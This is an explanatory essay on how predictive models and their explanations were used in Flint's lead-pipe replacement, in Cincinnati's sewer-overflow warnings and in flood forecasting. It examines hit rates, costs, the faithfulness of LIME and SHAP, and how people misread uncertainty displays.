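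Crews used a phone and web app to select a home and enter the pipe material they had found. The entries went straight to a live map and determined what the contractors earned. Residents could look up their own address on a public map.

Schwartz and colleagues include a map of the model's predictions for a few Flint homes as of May 2018. A home at 91% stands next to and across the street from homes at 14% and 12%. According to the caption, the figures come from standard statistical methods and a published application of machine learning. This supports the method's credibility but doesn't explain why the predictions for these homes differ. The reason could be simple, such as someone having torn down and rebuilt a house, and a line of text on the map could have given it.

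The resident whose home has a 12% predicted chance of a hazardous pipe has grounds to object, even if she is given a reason for the prediction. A crew with a limited budget will go somewhere else first, leaving her with about one chance in eight that her family's water comes through such a pipe. Officials in Flint had already dismissed residents' complaints about the water once. Karen Weaver, the mayor, recalled people telling the city, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine."

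A feature attribution would not have helped this resident much. It might show that her house is newer than the one next door, but her estimate would still be 12%. It would help her more to know whether anyone has looked at her pipe, when a crew will come, and whether she should use a filter until then. In an interview for Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, Schwartz described the list as a way to decide which few hundred homes to visit next month. A percentage on a map doesn't make that purpose clear, and a resident can easily mistake it for a finding about her pipe.

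### The year without the model

Michael McDaniel, a retired National Guard general, ran FAST Start until his contract ended in the autumn of 2017. The city then hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, for $5 million. Alexis Madrigal's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Route Fifty, 2019) describes a poor handover. AECOM was due to start in October but had no signed contract until 28 December, so the two teams never overlapped. Schwartz emailed Alan Wong, AECOM's project manager, five times between January and May 2018 and got no answer. Wong said his company had only a "heat map", something like a PDF, but Schwartz said his team had offered a database with a probability for every address.

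In August, Bridge Michigan reported on a sworn statement in which Wong said he knew of no algorithm that could reliably predict the material of such old buried pipes. He added that developing a predictive model could cost up to $350,000. An appendix to the statement contained a map based on the university team's predictions.

AECOM divided its work into ten zones across the whole city. Wong explained that the administration did not want to tell a council member why there was no work in their district. Midway through the year, crews found lead in lines that had seemed to be copper because the small hydrovac holes had exposed only part of the pipe. Weaver replaced hydrovac inspections with full excavation. She also ordered crews to dig at every house in their work areas, including homes the model rated unlikely to have lead.

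The model predicted lead at 80% of homes in the Fifth Ward. From January to August, AECOM's contractors made 3,774 excavations across the city. They made 163 of these in the Fifth Ward and found lead in 156. In the Second Ward, they dug 1,220 times and found lead 46 times.

The year also provided an accidental test of the model's calibration. Webb and colleagues compared their earlier predictions with what the crews found in the five precincts where they dug most. The predictions implied about 300 hazardous lines in 1,565 excavations, but the crews found about 130. In one precinct the model predicted lead at 14% of homes, and 417 excavations found almost none. The hydrovacs may have missed some, but the model seems to have ranked neighbourhoods well and overstated the risk where lead was scarce. Some residents whose homes scored 12% or 14% may have faced almost no risk.

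The state, which was paying for the work, said it would suspend payments because the city had stopped prioritizing homes likely to have lead. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and residents had sued the city, and NRDC already had a settlement with it. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the city agreed in February 2019 to use the model to choose up to 5,200 addresses and, with few exceptions, to dig at those addresses first. The court approved the change in March, and the list came to about 4,000 homes.

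### Reconciling the hit rates

Published accounts put the hit rate at 70% or 80% before the change of contractor and at 15% or 21% after it. They cover different dates and count different things:

| Hit rate | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | To September 2017 | Visits made to replace a line |
| 68% | To September 2017 | Lines replaced at all homes with a known pipe material, 4,419 of 6,506 |
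| 70% | To the end of 2017 | Lines replaced at all homes inspected, 6,228 of 8,833 |
| 21% | Part of 2018 | An analysis filed in court, published without its counts |
| 15% | 2018, to mid-December | Lead found at all homes explored, 1,567 of 10,531 |
| 32% | January 2019 to October 2020 | Lines replaced at all homes excavated, 1,770 of 5,616 |

The 81% and 68% figures cover the same period, but the 68% includes homes that the researchers selected for inspection to learn about the city, some because the model's predictions for them were uncertain. The 80% that Schwartz often quotes covers only visits where the crew intended to replace the line, so the fair comparison is 70% against 15% in 2018.

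The 21% comes from Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019), which quotes a local news report. Webb and colleagues found that the rate was below 20% in every month of 2018, so the 21% can't be an earlier reading of the 15%. Whoever calculated it must have counted differently.

The last row is the difference between the totals in Michigan DEQ's *DEQ Actions Summary* (2019) and those in a later court order. BlueConduit's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* reports that the rate reached 70% once the model was back in use, but it averaged 32% over the longer period. A ranked list should produce this pattern, because crews first visit the homes most likely to have lead pipes and find fewer as they move down the list.

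### What each replaced line cost

If the hit rate is *r*, a crew digs 1/*r* holes for each hazardous line it finds, and all but one of those holes expose copper. At $5,000 for a replacement and $2,500 for a wasted dig, the cost of each replaced line is

$$C(r)=5000+2500\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)$$

The cost per find is about $6,050 with 6,228 finds in 8,833 digs, and about $19,300 with 1,567 finds in 10,531 digs. Webb and colleagues use $3,000 as the cost of a wasted dig, which raises the two figures to about $6,250 and $22,200.

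Small improvements in the hit rate save the most money when the rate is low. Raising it from 15% to 20% saves about $4,170 per replaced line, while raising it from 80% to 85% saves about $180. A better model therefore helps a city where lead is scarce much more than one where most homes have it.

The $19,300 figure is probably too high. AECOM used hydrovacs for part of 2018, and those inspections cost $300 or less. The figure is also based on every copper dig being avoidable, but Flint eventually excavated almost every address, so the city would have paid for most of the 2018 copper digs later anyway. Residents with lead pipes lost out because they waited longer for new ones.

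### Whether distrust caused the drop

WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* (2019) blames the programme's troubles on politics and on residents' mistrust of the model. There is some evidence for the mistrust. Wong said the city would have had to tell people, "You'll have to trust a computer model", and that people would not trust one.

The crews had departed from the model's predictions before residents' opinions of it could have had much effect. AECOM did not answer Schwartz's emails, and it drew its zones to satisfy the council. Residents would also have complained about a neighbour's house going first if the city had used perfect records, because they objected to waiting. Weaver insisted on full excavation after the hydrovac crews made errors unrelated to the model. She later said that residents had distrusted the government more than the model.

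Another possible cause is that crews had already finished the easy homes. A rough estimate from the final totals is that 5,400 to 6,800 hazardous lines were still in use at the start of 2018, depending on whether one counts lines that the city cut off and capped without replacing. Even a perfect list of 10,531 homes could therefore have reached a hit rate of only 51% to 64%, so some of the fall from 70% was unavoidable. Picking at random from the homes not yet inspected would have given 23% to 29%. The actual rate of 15% was worse than random because the crews dug most where lead was rarest. Spreading the work evenly across the city can't explain that either, as about a third of the excavations up to August were in the Second Ward.

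The settlement originally required excavations at 18,000 homes, which may have made this easier to overlook, because a hole that exposed copper counted as much as one that exposed lead. But that target was already in force for most of 2017, when the hit rate was high, so it can't have been the main cause.

The city underrelied on the model. Experiments measure underreliance by counting how often people reject correct predictions they have seen, but the people directing the crews in Flint may never have opened the address-level predictions. If they hadn't, a better explanation inside the database would have made no difference to them. The city resumed using the model because of a lawsuit and a court order that made the model's list binding, and nobody has reported that the city received a better explanation first.

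### Flint in 2026 and the inventory rules

The court accepted the model only for deciding the order of work. In 2020 the city wanted to skip 180 homes in two neighbourhoods dating mostly from the 1990s or later, arguing that lead was very unlikely there. City officials based this on the age of the homes and on incomplete records. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) rejected the city's position. The parties had agreed that only an excavation could verify a line, and the judge held that likelihood "addresses only the question of priority". The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the 180 homes, and three of the eight lines crews had already dug up there needed replacing.

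Flint finished checking and replacing its service lines on 31 July 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) gives the state's count of 31,930 excavated addresses. Crews replaced 11,600 lines, cut and capped 1,380, and found copper at 18,950. That day, they also disconnected the water at the last property whose owner had refused an inspection. The work cost roughly $140 million, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026), a statement from Michigan's environment department (EGLE). At $2,500 each, the excavations that found copper would account for about $47 million of that, which is roughly what Flint paid to prove to residents that their lines were copper instead of giving them a predicted probability.

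Few cities will have that kind of money, and many now buy predictions. Schwartz and Abernethy founded BlueConduit in 2019 to sell them, and Webb and McDaniel joined it. Most of the people who vouch for the model's record in Flint therefore have a financial interest in it, although the excavation counts behind the record are public. *Getting the Lead Out*, a promotional article from the University of Michigan, credits the company with inventories of 6.6 million service lines in more than 350 communities.

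Much of the demand for lead pipe predictions comes from regulation. In 2021 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its lead rule to require water systems to compile inventories of their service lines. Michigan gave its suppliers until 16 October 2024 to compile theirs and requires them to replace an average of 5% of their lead lines a year, as Planet Detroit reports. According to the University of Michigan, the EPA and environmental agencies in various states include predictive modelling in their guidance on inventories.

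Guidance that recommends using a model to find lead pipes does not establish that a low score can count as proof of copper. Once a utility records a line as safe, it has no reason to inspect it later. The inventory should therefore show residents whether someone has seen their pipe or a model has predicted its material.

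## Sewer overflow warnings in Cincinnati

In Flint, the people directing the crews may never have opened the predictions for individual homes. In *XAI Tools in the Public Sector*, Maltbie, Niu and colleagues (2021) showed a hydrologist and an operational manager at the sewer district in Cincinnati, Ohio, the output of three tools for explaining a model's predictions, and recorded what they thought of it. The district had not yet put the model to use.

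The Metropolitan Sewer District of Greater Cincinnati has over 850,000 customers and more than 3,000 miles of combined sewers, which carry household sewage and storm water in the same pipes. Nearly 860 American cities and towns have such systems. In heavy rain the pipes fill, and the mixture spills untreated into rivers at points called outfalls. The district warns residents when the weather forecast suggests an overflow could happen within a day. Staff like this method because they can easily justify a warning and quickly see why one was wrong. But many of the warnings are false, so residents ignore them. The district hoped a neural network would raise fewer false alarms.

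### A forecast from 720 readings

The researchers built the network for one outfall, using about a year of data. A rain gauge measured rainfall, and a sensor at the outfall measured the water level. Sensors in a manhole about 450 feet upstream measured the water's level, velocity and flow. The sensors recorded at different rates, so the researchers interpolated between readings to line them up at five-minute steps. The network takes twelve hours of these readings, with five readings at each of 144 steps for a total of 720 inputs, and forecasts whether the outfall will overflow within the next hour.

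The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design for data that arrive in sequence. It processes the 12 hours in order and updates its internal numbers at each step, so rain at 3 am can still affect a forecast made at 2 pm. An engineer can't interpret those numbers the way she could interpret a model that adds points for a pipe's age.

Overflows are rare, so the researchers oversampled them, making them more common in the training data than in reality. They acknowledge that this may have affected the explanations in ways they did not explore. Oversampling also tends to make a model's probabilities too high, and the paper reports no calibration check.

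### Counting the false alarms

Maltbie and colleagues tested the network on two months of data. They also tested the rules that RuleMatrix, one of the three explanation tools, had derived from the network. For comparison with the district's current practice, they worked out what would have happened if it had issued a warning on every day with half an inch of rain. The last column follows from the precision:

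| Warning system | What it counts | Recall | Precision | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Five-minute intervals | 78.9% | 41.3% | 1.4 |
| RuleMatrix's rules | Five-minute intervals | 43.2% | 17.3% | 4.8 |
| Half an inch of rain | Days | 100% | 20% | 4 |

About 59 of every 100 intervals that the network flagged were false alarms. For the rules it was 83.

The published rates also imply that only about one interval in 280 needed a warning, so a system that never gave one would have been right more than 99% of the time. Over two months, that is around 60 intervals. If each overflow accounts for the 12 intervals in the hour before it, the test included only about five overflows. The 78.9% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how the network would perform over several years.

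The rainfall rule's precision counts storms, while the network's counts intervals, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The network's figure is twice the rule's, and Maltbie and colleagues conclude that the network is more precise than the current practice. If a storm passes without an overflow, the rule has raised one false alarm, but the network might have raised none or flagged 40 intervals in a row. The network's false alarms over the two months total roughly 70 intervals. If they all came from two storms, residents would hardly notice them, but if they were scattered over 30 days, residents would soon ignore the warnings.

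The mismatch can also make the network look worse than it is. If it gives a warning 50 minutes before an overflow and drops it ten minutes later, its recall falls even though residents were warned in time. The rainfall rule also had an advantage because it used actual rainfall. The district has to rely on forecasts, so its real warnings probably do worse than the rule did. A fair comparison would count how many overflows each system warned of and how many days it gave a needless warning. Those counts would still not reflect that a day's notice is more useful to a resident than an hour's.

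### How the three tools explain a forecast

Suppose, to take an invented case, that after a wet morning the network puts the chance of an overflow at 60%.

LIME runs the network on altered versions of the 12-hour record and fits a simple model to the resulting forecasts. By default, it lists the ten inputs with the largest weights in that model, such as the rainfall at 3:10 am, and shows whether each one counts for or against the forecast.

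SHAP gives each of the 720 inputs a share of the credit for a prediction. An exact Shapley calculation was impossible because it would have to account for every possible set of inputs, and there are more of these than atoms in the observable universe. The researchers instead used a version based on a shortcut called DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values for the wet morning with those for a reference record, then works backwards through the layers to divide the difference among the readings.

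RuleMatrix builds a surrogate for the whole network. In Cincinnati it produced 19 rules that apply in order and compare readings with thresholds. A rule might be "if the manhole level is above 2 and the latest rainfall is above 0.1, expect an overflow." Such a rule is easy to follow, but the accuracy figures imply that the rules missed at least 36 of every 79 intervals in which the network gave a correct warning. The two would still agree on at least 98% of all intervals, because both predict "no overflow" nearly all the time. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a surrogate as matching its model 98% of the time even if it misses almost half of the model's correct warnings.

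The failure of these rules isn't evidence against Rudin's case for readable models, because RuleMatrix imitates the network and nobody trained a readable model directly on the overflows. A simple rule based on the current water level at the outfall and how fast it is rising would have been an obvious model to try, since the outfall overflows when the water rises above its capacity.

### What the hydrologist and the manager noticed

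The researchers met the two experts in three one-hour video calls and exchanged emails with them. They presented the tools' own charts and held an interactive session in which the experts could explore beyond the prepared results. The experts did not think the RuleMatrix hierarchy captured the relevant knowledge about overflows. They liked both LIME and SHAP but came to prefer SHAP, partly because LIME became confusing when it showed many inputs.

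Maltbie and colleagues take this as a sign that experts value soundness over simplicity. They measured simplicity by entropy, which is low when many of the numbers in an explanation are the same. An explanation that gave all 720 readings equal weight would therefore score as perfectly simple but be useless. The experts' comments are better evidence, but they come from only two people.

LIME and SHAP explained the same network very differently. LIME's ten-item lists attributed most of the influence to rainfall, especially near the start of the 12 hours. SHAP spread the influence fairly evenly across the five sensors and concentrated it just before the overflow. Part of the difference came from the length of LIME's lists, since its weights also evened out when it showed 100 or 720 inputs.

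The experts expected to see rainfall in the explanation, because storm water is the main cause of overflows, and seeing it there helped them trust the results. Their agreement shows that the explanation was plausible, but not that it was faithful to the model. A hydrologist who had never seen the network could have produced an equally convincing list with rainfall at the top.

The experts had not thought velocity was useful for prediction, but the SHAP plots led them to discuss how velocity and flow together might help. Water slows down when the pipe ahead is full, so a rising level with a falling velocity may be an early sign of trouble. But flow is velocity multiplied by the cross-section of the water, which depends on the level, so the three manhole readings largely repeat one another. SHAP may have divided importance among all three when the network could have learned as much from two.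 Training the network again without velocity would show whether its precision and recall fall, but the paper reports no such test.

The paper also suggests that watching readings such as velocity could give the district two to four hours to send engineers to a site. However, the network forecasts only one hour ahead, and SHAP attributed most of the influence to readings from right before the overflow. The explanation prompted the idea of a longer warning time, but the results do not yet support it.

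### The deletion test

To check whether the explanations were sound, their word for faithful, the researchers ran a deletion test:

1. Record the network's forecast for a 12-hour record.
2. Sort the inputs by the influence that the tool gives them.
3. Remove the top *k* inputs and run the network again.
4. Measure how far the forecast moves.

In symbols, the change is

$$\Delta_k=\bigl|f(x)-f(x_{-k})\bigr|$$

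where *f(x)* is the original forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *f(x<sub>−k</sub>)* is the forecast without the top *k* inputs. If the tool has found the readings on which the network relies, removing them should move the forecast a long way.

| Inputs removed | Share of all inputs | Average change, LIME | Average change, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.0028 | 0.0217 |
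| 200 | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.1050 |

A change of 0.0007 would lower the hypothetical forecast from 60% to 59.93%. An engineer who sees ten readings listed as the main reasons for a warning would expect the warning to weaken without them, but removing them hardly changed the forecast on average. Removing SHAP's top 200 inputs would lower the hypothetical forecast to about 50%, a meaningful drop. But a list of 200 items is too long to read, and the experts saw SHAP's results as coloured plots instead.

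A defender of short lists could reply that neighbouring readings are redundant. Suppose the network responds to the highest water level in the past hour. Deleting the highest of the 12 readings would barely change the forecast, because the next highest is nearly the same, so each reading would look irrelevant on its own even though deleting all 12 would change the forecast completely. Rain data is also redundant. The reading at 3:10 am resembles the one at 3:15, and the same rain later raises the water level in the manhole. The network could therefore depend heavily on rain even if ten deletions barely change its forecast.

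This reply is sound, but it supports the network's use of rain better than it supports the list. If neighbouring readings could replace the ten listed, LIME could just as well have listed others. An engineer can conclude from the list at most that rain early in the window mattered. Testing that would require deleting the whole group of early readings, but the researchers only deleted individual ones. With five sensors and 12 hours, grouping the readings by sensor and hour would give 60 blocks, few enough to show on one chart. Treating each sensor as a single input would leave only 32 possible sets of sensors, so SHAP could calculate the shares without approximation.

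The test has other weaknesses. The network needs 720 numbers, so each deleted reading must be replaced with another value, which the paper does not specify. Zero would be normal for rainfall but might be impossible for water level, in which case the change would partly measure how the network reacts to strange data. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that deletion test results can depend on how researchers alter the inputs and on which outcome the model predicts, and that different versions of the test can disagree. One alternative is to retrain the model without the deleted inputs, so that its training data has the same gaps.

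The dependence on the outcome could matter a great deal in Cincinnati. Nearly all the intervals were calm, so their forecasts were presumably close to zero, and deleting readings can't lower such forecasts much. If calm intervals dominated the averages, the changes would have been small for any explanation. The researchers don't report which intervals they used.

The test also had no baseline. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes a version that deletes inputs twice, once starting from the most important and once from the least important. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the order made no difference. Without a comparison like this, or one with ten readings picked at random, we can't tell whether LIME's 0.0007 is better than chance. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025)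 uses artificial data instead, so the researchers know which points matter and can compare the explanation with them.

### When explanation methods disagree

Conflicts like the one between LIME and SHAP are common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, 21 of whom had seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them said the sizes of the attributions were not comparable, because LIME's numbers are the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP's are shares of a total. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

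The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

If LIME's ten inputs were all early rainfall and SHAP's ten all came from the last few minutes, their agreement would be zero.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. The methods tended to disagree more when the model was more complex or had more inputs. They disagreed severely on an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic, and most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top inputs in the same position. For photographs, where the inputs were whole regions of the picture instead of single pixels, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the inputs very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The Cincinnati network is also an LSTM and has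 720 inputs, so the methods will probably disagree severely on it too. The result for photographs is a further reason to try hourly blocks.

The data scientists had no reliable way to decide which explanation to believe. In a separate exercise, 14 participants said they came across such disagreements in their daily work. Half relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no answer, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. When participants had to choose between conflicting charts, about a third of their reasons were that one chart fitted their intuition better. In Cincinnati, relying on intuition would favour LIME, because everyone expects rainfall to matter, but the results of deleting 200 inputs favour SHAP.

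Maltbie and colleagues call both explanations valid. They could be right, since the early rain later raises the water at the outfall, and a forecast can depend on the storm through either measurement. But an operator who wants to know what to watch gets two different answers, and the charts don't help her choose between them.

Researchers have tried several ways to deal with disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree. This may make the model easier to explain, but two explanations can agree and both be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) instead displays the disagreement. In its loan example, LIME and one version of SHAP found that being in some of the older age groups lowered the prediction, while another version of SHAP found almost no effect. The paper recommends presenting such cases as uncertain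 rather than forcing them into a single explanation. This approach seems more useful for a sewer district.

LIME can also give different explanations of the same prediction, because it draws its altered cases at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared repeated explanations of one fixed model of census data and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. In the same study, grouping people's ages into bands before giving them to the model changed the attributions, SHAP's more than LIME's, but hardly altered the ranking of the inputs. The ranking may therefore be more dependable than the sizes of the attributions when there are few inputs, though even the ranking may be unstable with 720 nearly interchangeable readings.

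### Misreading attribution charts

A chart that accurately shows how a model behaves doesn't help someone who misreads it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes, along with charts from one of two explanation tools. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For instance, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed. One of the others saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

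The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One problem was that the data redundantly recorded education in two columns, which split its importance between them and made each look minor. Three of the 11 participants noticed this. The manhole sensors in Cincinnati raise the same problem, with three overlapping readings instead of two.

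In a larger survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, at most 5.6% could accurately explain what the score on a chart's axis meant, and about half did not understand the charts at all. Some participants saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the true charts, but were about as willing to deploy it.

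Half of the survey used SHAP and the other half used charts of an inherently interpretable model, which adds up one curve per input. People read the interpretable model's charts more accurately, and the two models predicted incomes about equally well (0.907 and 0.904 on the test data). That supports Rudin's position, at least for a table of census data. Kaur and colleagues also found that people with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were more reluctant to use the model.

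Later work has found similar problems among other groups. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused explanation tools or trusted them too much. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, some experts described SHAP plots as "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", though they conceded that a plot could show a customer what to ask more about.

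*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested charts from LIME, SHAP and three other tools on non-experts, with 818 participants across its studies. The charts explained biased models that decided on loans. People who understood the charts better trusted the models less, mainly because they noticed the bias. In Cincinnati, the rainfall chart inspired trust, but most of the network's warnings were false, so a chart that helped the experts understand the network well might have made them more cautious.

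The experiment by Baer and colleagues comes closest to the Cincinnati charts because it also used readings over time. The researchers gave 200 people heatmaps meant to highlight the part of a series that a simulated model had used to make its decision, then asked them to predict the model's decisions. The heatmaps overlapped with the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than guessing, and a few who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the model used. People's perceived understanding was related to their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. A utility seldom knows whether its explanations are fully correct, so it can't rely on staff saying they understand them.

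### Too inaccurate to adopt

Maltbie and colleagues write that LIME and SHAP were not accurate enough for the district to adopt. Strictly speaking, the inaccuracy was in the network, and no explanation could have removed it. They argue that explanations are useful during development, in response to the objection that explanations can wait until the network is better. Con Edison's engineers did find faults in the data by using explanations during development. The explanations in Cincinnati led to an idea about velocity but to no reported correction to the network.

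The two experts managed the district's sensor data and helped design the evaluation, so they probably knew more about the project than most staff who would use the warnings. Two of the paper's four authors also work for the district, but the paper does not say whether they are the two experts. Nobody asked the experts to explain what the charts' scores meant or to predict the network's output for a new storm.

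The experts also did not use the tools to decide whether to warn the public. The district's problem was false alarms, so an explanation would have been most useful if it had helped staff recognise them. An explanation that ranks rainfall first is unlikely to do that, because it usually rains before false alarms as well as before real overflows.

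## Flood forecasts and the display of uncertainty

In the spring of 1997, the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest, or reach its highest level, at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota. Officials there had little more than that number, and the river crested at 54.35 feet. The prediction came from a hydrological model, a set of equations for how rain and melting snow run into a river, not from machine learning. The case is still relevant because officials could misread a single number from a machine-learning model in the same way.

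### How people read "49 feet"

The National Weather Service's first outlook, on 13 February, called the potential for flooding "severe", meaning a crest at or above the record. The Army Corps of Engineers, which helps to build emergency levees, then asked for figures. According to a Weather Service timeline, the outlook of 27 February gave a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if a normal amount did. The figures helped the Corps obtain $8 million for early flood defences, but they also made 49 feet look like an upper limit, which the word "severe" had not implied.

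The outlook gave no figure for its uncertainty. Roger Pielke, who studies how policymakers use science, interviewed decision makers in the region that May. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a university course page from Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes his findings. Some thought the crest would fall between 47.5 and 49 feet, some took 49 feet as a maximum, and others expected exactly 49. Those who allowed for error gave estimates of it ranging from one to six feet.

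The higher number, which some officials took for a ceiling, had about an even chance of being too low. *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's inquiry into the flood, lists 12 years with such outlooks for East Grand Forks, the town across the river. The river reached or passed the higher number in six of those years, including 1997.

On 5 and 6 April a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation. More than the normal amount had now fallen, so the Weather Service dropped the words "with normal precipitation" from its statements but kept the figure of 49 feet. It repeated that figure every day until 14 April, when it issued its first true crest forecast, of 50 feet. The inquiry found that the repetition made people more certain of the number. People also found 49 feet reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the record set by the 1979 flood, which the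 city had survived.

The Weather Service then raised the forecast in steps, reaching 54 feet on the evening of 18 April, after levees had begun to fail. Each time, crews prepared to add one more foot, until it was too late to move workers and materials to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022) reports that the earthen levees could protect the city to 52 feet (49 feet plus a three-foot safety margin). Ninety percent of the 52,500 residents evacuated, and the flood damaged 83% of homes. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* puts the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion.

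In *Lessons from the flood* (2007), Lynn Stauss, the mayor of East Grand Forks, told the Associated Press that residents would have been better prepared if forecasters had been more precise or had stressed the uncertainty. He was speaking with ten years of hindsight, but some officials did allow for error at the time. On 16 April, when the forecast was still about 50 feet, the Corps alerted its crews to raise the levees to 54 feet. In *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, Todhunter (2011) blames forecasters for communicating the uncertainty poorly, decision makers for misunderstanding it, and both groups for giving too little thought to the worst case.

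### Why the river rose higher

The model predicts how much water will flow past a point each second. Forecasters convert the flow to a height with a rating curve, a graph drawn from past measurements of both. Nobody had measured the river above its record level, so the software extrapolated the curve.

According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, the river rose about 3.8 feet higher than predicted from the model's flow and the extended curve. Of that difference, 2.0 feet came from the river's very gentle slope, which allows the same flow to occur at different heights as a flood builds and recedes. Bridges accounted for 0.8 feet, and an early peak in the flow that the model missed accounted for 0.4 feet. The remaining 0.6 feet was unexplained.

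The inquiry recommended forecasts that give a probability for each river level. By 2009 the Weather Service was issuing them for the Red River. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reports an outlook with a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo. Forecasters ran the model once for each of the past 58 years, using that year's weather, to get a range of possible crests. The river later crested at nearly 41 feet, which is consistent with the outlook's even odds of a crest above 38.6 feet.

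This method varies only the weather. If forecasters had used it in 1997 with the old rating curve, every run would have contained the same error in converting flow to height. The range of crests shown to officials would probably have been too narrow, because it would have left out one of the main sources of uncertainty.

The people interviewed for the inquiry disagreed about how to show uncertainty, so asking officials what they want doesn't settle the question either. Some wanted a single best estimate and others a full set of probabilities. Some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. Others would accept a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet, which would not have helped in Grand Forks.

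### The chance of overtopping a levee

In an invented example, a city has a 52-foot levee and a forecast crest of 49 feet. The forecast's standard error, a measure of how far such forecasts typically miss, is 3 feet. If the errors follow a bell curve, the levee's top is exactly one standard error above the forecast, and the chance of overtopping is

$$P(\text{crest}>52)=P\left(Z>\frac{52-49}{3}\right)=P(Z>1)\approx 16\%$$

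where *Z* is the error measured in standard errors. A dot chart can show the same forecast without a formula. It has 20 dots spread along a scale of river heights, and each stands for a 5% chance. Three of them lie above 52 feet, so the official can count the chance as 3 in 20.

Whether to raise the levee also depends on the cost of the work and the loss it might prevent. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of overtopping now, *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance after the work, *L* the loss if the city floods and *C* the cost. On average, raising the levee pays if

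$$(p_0-p_1)\,L>C$$

Suppose a flood would cost $500 million and the city could raise the levee to 55 feet. The expected saving depends heavily on the standard error:

| Standard error | Chance of a crest above 52 feet | Chance of a crest above 55 feet | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (49 feet is exact) | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 3 feet | 15.9% | 2.3% | $68 million |
| 5 feet | 27.4% | 11.5% | $80 million |

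If raising the levee costs $50 million and the most likely crest is 49 feet, an official who takes that forecast as exact will leave the levee alone, while one who knows that its standard error is 3 feet will raise it.

The table also shows that a display that understates uncertainty can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the work costs $75 million and the true standard error is 5 feet, but the city's chart assumes 3 feet. The official counts three dots, calculates correctly and leaves the levee as it is, although raising it would have been worth the cost. She also won't learn that even the higher levee would have about one chance in nine of overtopping, which is a strong reason to plan an evacuation.

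A crest of 54.35 feet or higher at Grand Forks had about one chance in 27 if the forecast's standard error was 3 feet, and about one in seven if it was 5 feet. The 5-foot figure is more realistic because past errors there were about 10% of the forecast.

The rule averages losses over many floods, but a city that loses most of its homes can't average that loss with luckier years, so it may reasonably pay more than the rule suggests. The rule also assumes that a levee holds until water reaches the top, but in Grand Forks some gave way slightly below 52 feet.

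### The hurricane cone

Forecasters often draw the uncertainty as a shape, and people can misread that too. The best-known example is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center publishes for each storm. It starts at the storm's present position and widens along the predicted track. As Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) explain in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, the Center drew a circle around each predicted position, with a radius equal to its average forecast error over the previous ten years, and joined the circles. The storm's centre stayed inside the cone about two-thirds of the time. The circles were the same size for every storm in a given year, whatever the storm's size or strength.

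One storm centre in three leaves the cone, and damaging winds can extend hundreds of miles from the centre. Residents just outside the cone may still think they are safe, treating its edge as a limit, as some officials in Grand Forks did with 49 feet. Others focus on the thin line down the middle. A government survey after the 2004 hurricanes found that too many people had undue confidence in that line, and several television stations removed it from their maps. Broad and colleagues gathered evidence from interviews, surveys, newspapers and 962 public comments. It shows that people misread the cone, but not how many did or whether the misreading changed who evacuated.

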